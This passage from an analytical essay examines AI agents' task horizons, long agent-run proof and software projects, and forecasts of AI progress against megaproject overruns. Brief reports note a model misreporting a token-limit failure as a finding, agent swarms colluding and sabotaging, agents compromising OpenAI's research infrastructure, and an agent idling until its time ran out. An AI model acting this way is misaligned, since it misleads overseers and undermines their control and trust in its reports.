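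If the 9% success rate on year-long projects were an independent chance on every attempt, a client could run 25 agents on the same project and have a 90% chance that at least one finished it. If the agent can instead reliably do 9% of such projects and can't do the rest, running the other 24 agents would not help.

Zhao also tested whether a longer task makes the same steps harder. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by another 24. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains (87%) and 573 of 800 at the long ones (72%). For gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points. The largest single cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models doing artificial sums, so stronger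 agents may not lose as much accuracy. But length did make identical work harder for these models, which the transport and dam data could not establish for people.

### Whether growth has to speed up

If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, agents would take about 14 months, or four doublings, to get from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks, and the same time to get from ten-year tasks to 160-year tasks. Many forecasters find it implausible that the two would take equally long. An agent that can work for an hour still has to learn how to plan a longer job, keep track of it and recover from mistakes, but an agent that can do ten-year tasks already has those skills, and it is hard to say what else it would need for 160-year tasks. So each doubling should take less improvement than the one before, and the length of tasks agents can do should grow faster than exponentially.

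Kwa thinks a version of this argument is good. An AI with all the abilities of a person could match people on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to rise above the trend at some point.

The date depends almost entirely on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings take

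3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the total is six years, and if each takes 20% less, it is a year and a half. Kwa notes that there is little data on this speedup. In one forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, changing it moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

METR's March 2025 data fit an exponential curve much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a particular date. The doubling time has since fallen by nearly half, as we would expect if the argument is right. But this could be a one-time drop caused by a change in how companies train models, such as the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, after which the doubling time would stay constant.

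The argument also conflicts with the curve that METR fits. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of ten-year tasks succeeds on only 16% of 160-year ones. Success rates on both would be nearly equal only if difficulty stopped rising with length at some point. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so this can happen, but they warn that the curve beyond 30 hours could just as well be unusually steep.

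Human projects give some reason to doubt that a 160-year task differs from a ten-year task only in length. In Cooper's rework model, errors do more damage the longer they go undetected. A longer project also faces more changes in law, prices and needs. But much of this damage comes from waiting for feedback and from outside events, neither of which a time horizon measures. An agent with an infinite time horizon would match a skilled person on work of any length, so it could still finish late and over budget, as skilled people do.

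### Benchmarks and workplaces

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on tasks its staff had delegated to AI agents. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. METR's curve with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts a success rate of about 83% for tasks of that length.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data, along with figures Google published for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He compares 80% horizons inside the two companies with those implied by benchmarks. He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to METR's scale.

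| Comparison at 80% success | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The original AI 2027 forecast | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

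The ratios above 100 cast doubt on extrapolations from METR's chart more than on its measurements. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of nearly seven working weeks, but METR's November update put the leading models' 50% horizon at about one 40-hour week. That implies an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam's claim about slow growth is less convincing. If the slope is 0.6 and the mix of tasks stayed the same, an increase from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours means that the 50% horizon grew nearly sixfold, or about two and a half doublings. Over the eight months from March to November, that is one doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's trend. With a slope of 0.8, the doubling time would be a little over four months. But staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the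 models improved, which could bias these estimates in either direction.

One of the three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert to a time horizon. The conversion assumes that a given score corresponds to the same horizon for new models as for older ones, and METR's tests were least reliable for the strongest models. The objection does not apply to the 46%, which involves no conversion.

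Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. If so, data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do, and the ratios of 133 and 177 would partly reflect differences between companies' models. Such a lead would not explain the gaps of 33 and 41 between the same models' benchmark and workplace results. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

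The third is that some workplace tasks may be impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the idea behind them does not work. This could distort 80% horizons badly. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that makes its 80% horizon ten times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. The effect is much smaller in the middle of the curve. With 15% of tasks impossible, 46% overall would mean 54% of the possible ones, still far below 83%.

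So impossible tasks could account for much of Naam's ratio but only a small part of the gap on tasks of two to four hours. The rest of that gap probably comes from what METR leaves out of its tasks. METR's earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check did. Kwa adds that companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so almost any benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate how well models do ordinary work.

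Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Agents pass most benchmark tasks that take two to four hours, so length cannot explain the gap on tasks of that duration. In a megaproject, context and judgement therefore seem to be more immediate obstacles than duration. A subway planner, for example, has to know why the operators want a second crossover and whether they would accept one fewer, and no program can grade the answer.

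## What AI agents have done on work that takes people months or years

Most of the largest projects that AI agents completed in 2026 were mathematical proofs or pieces of software, and agents finished some of them in days or weeks when people had set aside years. Programs graded nearly all of the work in these projects, which is not possible for a subway plan.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

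Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Mathematicians have since wanted to formalise it, which means rewriting every step in a language a computer can check. This is slow because the formal version must include all the steps that human readers fill in for themselves. Wiles also relied on centuries of earlier results, most of which had not been formalised.

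Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort since 2024 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a language called Lean. He has a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The written plan for the first phase is 86 pages long.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did the job in 11 days, as Anthropic announced the following month. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of the main public library of formal mathematics. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, occasionally told them what to do first. Lean checked every step, and another program confirmed that the theorem they proved matched the one in the public library word for word.

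The agents produced about 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for its newest model, which would put the cost of the output at $240,000. The agents used an older internal model and also read a great deal of text, so the real cost was probably higher.

Comparing 11 days with five years somewhat overstates the agents' speed. Five years is the length of a grant, and nobody knows how long Buzzard's group would have taken. The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and built on a library that people had spent years writing. But even if a well-run human team could have finished in one year, the agents would still have been about 33 times faster.

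### Keeping track of the work

The first attempts failed. The agents proved some theorems quickly, then lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts produced only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

The project recovered when Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that he and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where they work, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. If a statement was too hard, an agent could split it into smaller ones and record that the original depended on them. Other agents could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement had a plain-language description, so agents could find and reuse what others had proved.

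This is better evidence about coordination than most comparisons between subways or reactors, because the theorem stayed the same while the organisation of the work changed. Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, and the agents had learned something from the failed attempts, so it isn't a clean experiment. Still, the agents could prove the theorems all along, but failed until they had a reliable record of what remained to be done.

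In November Anthropic repeated the proof with a newer model and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team, with a third as many tokens and a proof a seventh as long.

Nobody directed the agents during the run, although the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. But Anthropic had given them 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions those milestones needed, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is part of planning, the step that Cotra doubted agents could divide among themselves. So the November run shows that agents can organise a thousand workers once someone has divided the project into milestones,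 which is a weaker result than running the whole project.

A lead with 999 helpers could easily become a bottleneck. If each helper asked one question that took a minute to answer, the lead would spend almost 17 of the 28.7 hours answering them. The agents instead used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Computing capacity was a bigger problem. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the memory, disk or processor was overloaded. For the large run, it gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

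The larger team probably also spent more of its time waiting or reading. Even if the first team had as many as 100 agents, each wrote about 227,000 tokens an hour on average, compared with about 70,000 for each agent in the November run.

### A 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. They announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but one part had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The managers in Cooper's studies also counted faulty work as finished.

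Two groups used agents to formalise it in 2026. The first, based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked from January to August and completed four of the main theorems. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that one of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalise. The agents worked directly from 15 books and papers, and one run lasted more than nine days. They kept a map of the proof that included failed approaches, to avoid repeating them. When something in the sources looked doubtful, the system stopped and asked a person.

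The Tsinghua project also gives a rare measurement of a long chain of dependent steps. Its network contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458. If every statement took equally long, no team could have been more than 66 times as fast as a single worker. The actual speedup from working in parallel was 4.2 times. Part of the shortfall may come from a rule that changes affecting the whole project had to be made one at a time.

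In early September Zhou Yuan, one of the Tsinghua researchers, said that a complete formalisation of the classification was still a very long way off. On 26 October the company Axiom Math released one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean.

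There was no human schedule to compare with those 24 days, but we can roughly estimate the work involved. Feit and Thompson's original paper has 255 pages, and formalising it took 90 person-years if 15 people worked on it full time for six years. At that rate, the whole 15,000 pages would take about 5,300 person-years, more than the 4,000 that a billion dollars would buy. The true figure might be a tenth as large, because many of the 15 probably worked part time and later theorems can reuse earlier ones. Even at 500 person-years, this would be the closest that agents have come to work on the scale of a megaproject.

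People did more work on this proof than on Fermat. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial plan of the proof, and their paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors. 虎嗅网 reports that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. If all 31 people worked on all 24 days, they worked about three years in total, not counting the time spent building the system.

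The agents also found mistakes in the plan. Most were misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed real repairs. The worst was a false claim in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians who know the classification best, and proved a new theorem to fill the hole. Tunnel builders face a similar problem when the rock differs from the survey, but they may not find out until the machine gets stuck, whereas Lean rejected the faulty step as soon as the agents tried to use it.

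### Compilers, a browser and copied programs

Software teams have had to build their own equivalent of Lean. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. He put most of his own effort into the tests. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

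While the compiler was failing hundreds of small tests, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large job, and 16 agents were no faster than one because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler that he knew to be correct. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, and the new compiler compiled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in those randomly chosen files, so each agent could look for a different bug. This divided a job that had seemed indivisible, but it was possible only because a correct compiler already existed.

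The compiler was still some way from a finished product. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimisations off, and by the end, adding new features often broke existing ones.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reported in January 2026 that a team of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and had written more than a million lines of code. In its earlier teams, agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Agents held on to the file for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did the work of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor had more success after it assigned planning and coding to different agents. Programmers who downloaded the browser soon after the announcement found that the code did not compile, so the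 number of lines is a poor measure of how much of a browser the agents had built.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives a more reliable measure of software work. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original, read the manual and see some example tests. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. The agent works alone, and when its history grows too long for the model to read, it continues from a condensed version.

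One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology tool with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a copy in 14 hours for $251. The copy passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which the benchmark counts as a failure, though the one failed test would probably matter little to a customer. In another run, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without help, at a cost of $2,600.

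Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch in July with 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs, The Decoder reported. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Import AI (2026), and could copy only simple programs such as a calendar. Some of the score could come from memory, because the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch found that agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of remembering and failed on some that the models did remember, so memory is unlikely to be the main reason for the scores.

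The table compares the projects that have usable figures. The costs of the two Fermat runs are estimates based on output tokens alone. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Time for people | Agents | Time for agents | Cost | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | five-year grant, unfinished | dozens | 11 days | about $240,000 | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | the same | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about $80,000 | Lean |
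| Classification of finite simple groups | perhaps 500 to 5,300 person-years | dozens | 24 days | – | Lean |
| C compiler | – | 16 | two weeks | $20,000 | tests and GCC |
| gotree | 2 to 17 weeks | 1 | 14 hours | $251 | 2,001 tests |

Nobody had published a schedule for the agents, so none of these figures measures an overrun. Anthropic and Axiom announced their proofs after finishing them, and Peng's experiment achieved more than he had expected. The table shows that agents can do some very long tasks quickly, but not whether they finish when predicted. Companies are also more likely to describe projects that worked than ones that failed.

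### The same models on ordinary work

Agents do much worse when nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer looks like. In the test that Hong reported in November, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. That test followed a similar one in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models jobs that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. They graded the results against the same list of requirements they would use for a person.

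The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of the models' work if an employee had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also be harder to meet. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

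The mistakes were the kind that would do great damage in a long project. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A person who trusted that report might have spent months following it up. In Cooper's rework model, this is an undiscovered error that other work already depends on.

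When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one that was hard to read. Yet a model about as capable as Fable 5.1 formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. So the length of a job tells us little about whether an agent can do it. It matters more whether the agent can find out that it has made a mistake. An agent working in Lean can find out within minutes that a proof is wrong, but Fable had no similar way to find out that its chart was ugly.

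Models are getting better at this sort of work too. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that job. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent in an early round completed 2.5% of them, according to a reader's comment on Epoch's post. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9%, and its successor did better, according to 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026).

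### When people have to check the work

If no program can check a piece of work, a person has to, and agents can write much faster than people can read. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 32 working years to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof and 108 to read Axiom's. Neither project could have finished in weeks if people had needed to approve each line.

Most software does need somebody's approval. The maintainers of a shared program usually read new code before deciding whether to accept it. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams, found in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes than others, but their reviews took 91% longer. It found no significant improvement from AI use at the level of whole companies. The strongest agents came later, and the amount of code waiting for review has surely grown since.

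Better agents reduce the burden of review by making fewer mistakes. The FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark measures whether the maintainers of open-source programs would accept code written by a model. 凤凰网 reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its highest setting, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1. If a reviewer has to read rejected changes as carefully as accepted ones, each accepted change now takes about two reviews instead of three.

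Suppose a programmer would take ten hours to write a change and a colleague would take two hours to review it, for a total of 12 hours of people's time. If an agent writes the changes and half of them are good enough, people spend four hours on reviews for each one they accept, so they can complete three times as many changes as before. Even if every change were good enough, they could complete only six times as many, however fast the agent writes. Amdahl's law again limits the gain, because each review still takes two hours.

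Many companies already let agents review each other's code. That helps with errors a second agent would notice, but less with a mistake like the one about the token limit if the reviewing agent shares the misunderstanding. It also doesn't settle whether the customer wanted the feature.

### What a megaproject would add

All of the successful projects had an exact goal before the work began. Fermat's theorem has not changed since he wrote it down in about 1637, and in MirrorCode the original program defines what the copy should do. The agents therefore did not have to decide what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest part of software. Weapon programmes avoid this step less often, as RAND's figures on cost growth showed.

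Most of the projects also repeated something that people had already done. A correct proof of Fermat's theorem and a working C compiler already existed, which showed that a solution was possible and roughly what it looked like. In this respect the projects were more like the later AP1000 reactors than the first ones. But agents don't always need a precedent. Recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced new mathematics, according to Anthropic, and Axiom's agents worked around a gap in the published proof.

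The work also split into pieces that rarely disturbed each other. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, others can rely on it without knowing how the agent proved it. Parnas recommended this kind of separation, and in mathematics it takes no extra design work. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a project that was even easier to divide, in which Claude made more than 30 biology models run about four times faster in just under four weeks. Each model was almost a separate job, and its speed could be measured on its own. The parts of a subway station are harder to separate, because moving a staircase can affect the ventilation, the fire plan and the street above.

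Mistakes were easy to undo. Agents could throw away a failed proof and start again, and Anthropic could restart half of its runs and lose only computer time. Lean also let the agents check their work after every step. Under the rework formula, a team that gets half its steps right does twice the planned work if it checks every step, but 6.5 times as much as planned if it checks only after every ten. By contrast, a contractor who pours a foundation in the wrong place has to break it up, and may not learn of the error until the walls go up.

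Every team also worked for a single owner. The November run had a lead whose instructions the helpers accepted, and no helper had its own budget to protect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They cooperate poorly as long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge, and Anthropic's experiments with swarms of agents led to collusion and sabotage. If the client, regulator, contractors and landowners in a megaproject each sent their own agents, those agents would be working under the conditions in which agents now cooperate poorly.

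## Forecasting projects run by AI

Nobody has yet run a megaproject with AI agents, so forecasters have no reference class for one. They can still ask which causes of overrun would remain if agents did the work.

### Which causes carry over

| Cause of overrun | Would it persist? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic estimates | Partly | Agents overestimate how long an attempt takes, but also how likely it is to succeed |
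| Understatement to win approval | Yes | People and companies still compete for money and permission |
| Selection | Yes, perhaps more | Agents can estimate more options, so the lowest estimate is further off |
| Outside events | Yes, but fewer | Shorter projects meet fewer events, though each one takes up more of the schedule |
| Rework | Depends on the work | Agents find errors quickly only where a program can check the result |
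| Communication | Much less within a team | Agents still wait for answers from people |
| Changing goals | Yes | People still decide what they want |

Agents tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, the reverse of the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast their time on 222 tasks and then timed them. The forecasts were too high in 83% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time, and the other two agents' were 30–40% too long. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found larger errors in older models. GPT-5's forecasts were typically six times the actual time. He thinks models learn from training data how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed.

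These results may not apply to long projects, because the typical task in AgentTime took an agent 6 to 13 minutes. Fable's forecasts grew only about eightfold when the actual time grew tenfold. If that pattern continued, Fable would stop overestimating at tasks of two or three hours, and it would expect a month-long task to take about two weeks. Astra's forecasts grew faster than the actual times, so if its pattern continued, it would expect a month-long task to take nearly four months. These data don't show whether agents would be optimistic about long projects.

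A schedule also depends on how many attempts the work needs, and agents are too optimistic about that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to solve each of 100 software problems. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before it attempted the problems, but it solved 22%. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, it would need an average of about 4.5 attempts per problem, rather than the one its estimates implied. Newer models may estimate their chances more accurately.

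Agents have better records than people do. In AgentTime, Sol could tell how long a finished run had taken to within about 7% when its log included times, but was typically wrong by a factor of five without them. A company that keeps its agents' logs could therefore build a reference class with little effort, though so far the logs would cover few projects lasting months.

Adding a safety margin to an agent's schedule may also slow the agent down. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. Giving it about 16 times as long improved the result on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of the 158 runs whose logs the researchers could classify, Astra seemed to finish the task and then paused until the time was up.

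Promoters would still understate costs and schedules because doing so serves their interests. A city competing for a federal grant benefits from a low estimate whether an engineer or an AI agent calculates it. The agency awarding the grant could use its own agents to check every application against similar past projects, which would make understatement harder. But companies that sell agents would also have a reason to promise quick results.

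AI agents could increase the overruns that come from choosing the lowest estimate, because they could make it easy to work out more options. In the earlier example, a government chose the cheapest-looking of ten equally expensive railway lines and had an overrun of about 45%. With 100 lines and the same 20% estimating error, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the overrun would be about 100%. Reducing the error to 5% would cut that overrun to 14%.

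Agents also create new kinds of outside events that can delay projects. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). A two-week stop adds 0.4% to a ten-year project but 50% to a four-week one. Faster projects will have fewer interruptions, but each one could cause a large percentage overrun.

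Rework depends on whether agents notice their mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished patches (proposed code changes). Reviewers based on GPT-5.2 Codex estimated on average that a patch had a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of the patches were correct. Similarly, managers at Cooper's client reported that a project was 70% complete when it was 30% complete. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of faulty patches they rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45% across the three models.

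Agents would lose less time communicating with each other, but they still depend on people. Over six months in 2026, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent does six hours of human work in one hour but waits three hours for someone to answer a question, the task takes four hours, and the agent is only 1.5 times as fast as the person. With a 15-minute wait, it would be almost five times as fast.

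Changing goals would probably remain a large cause of overruns, since government decisions caused most of the cost growth in the weapon programmes that RAND studied. Clients have less time to change their minds during a shorter project, but they may ask for more changes if agents can make them cheaply. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write.

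### From task length to a date

Before agents can run such projects, they must be able to do the work. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project originally decided what METR time horizon an automated coder would need, then predicted when AI models would reach it.

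In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

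The shorter doubling time changes the forecast more than the lower requirement does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching a one-year horizon takes nearly 11 doublings, which at four months each would happen in September 2029. Keeping the three-year requirement would add about six months, whereas keeping the 5.5-month doubling time would add 16 months. Kokotajlo's own median was earlier than September 2029, partly because doubling times can shorten in his model.

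By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a more basic problem. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what horizon an automated coder needs, and that "it's even unclear whether any finite value would" be enough. People also disagreed about how fast the doublings shorten, so the group added two other indicators, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

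Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. That gives

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The answer is much less sensitive to the finish line than the horizon method was. If an automated coder needed an uplift of 32, it would arrive less than four months later. But the current uplift matters a great deal. If it were 1.04 and not 2, the date would slip by 23 months, to spring 2030. If it were 4, the date would move to September 2027.

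All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the methods use the same model of AI progress and differ only in how they set the level needed for an automated coder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters still disagreed widely among themselves.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
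| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### How good the forecasts have been

The uplift method relies partly on people's reports of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still thought it had reduced their time by 20%.

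METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues explain that METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By contrast, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Lifland and colleagues argue that the trend in the staff's answers is informative even if they exaggerate, as long as they do so by about the same amount each time. That makes the doubling time more trustworthy than the current uplift, but the forecast depends on both.

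Ajeya Cotra's predictions missed in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 she guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours. In November METR put the leading models at about 40 hours, well above her first guess and well below her second. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither comparison is exact.

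AI progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027, which they considered the most likely year, although their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. By August the forecasters estimated the pace at 70–90%.

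In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance.

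All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, so his forecast moved earlier by more than two years in 12 weeks.

This evidence has weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If 80% of that 1.4-times acceleration came from AI, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety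 researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a speed-up of about 1.3 would hardly have surprised him.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power for training models and running experiments. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times. On these figures, making researchers about ten times as productive only doubled the speed of the whole project.

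In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it said that month that it had met the target. The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI both set the target and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence of good forecasting than a bridge opening on time. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

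Megaproject forecasts are mostly too low, so a planner can correct them by adding a percentage. Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow, so no such percentage would have helped. Planners can better account for errors in both directions by giving a wide range of dates.

### A worked forecast

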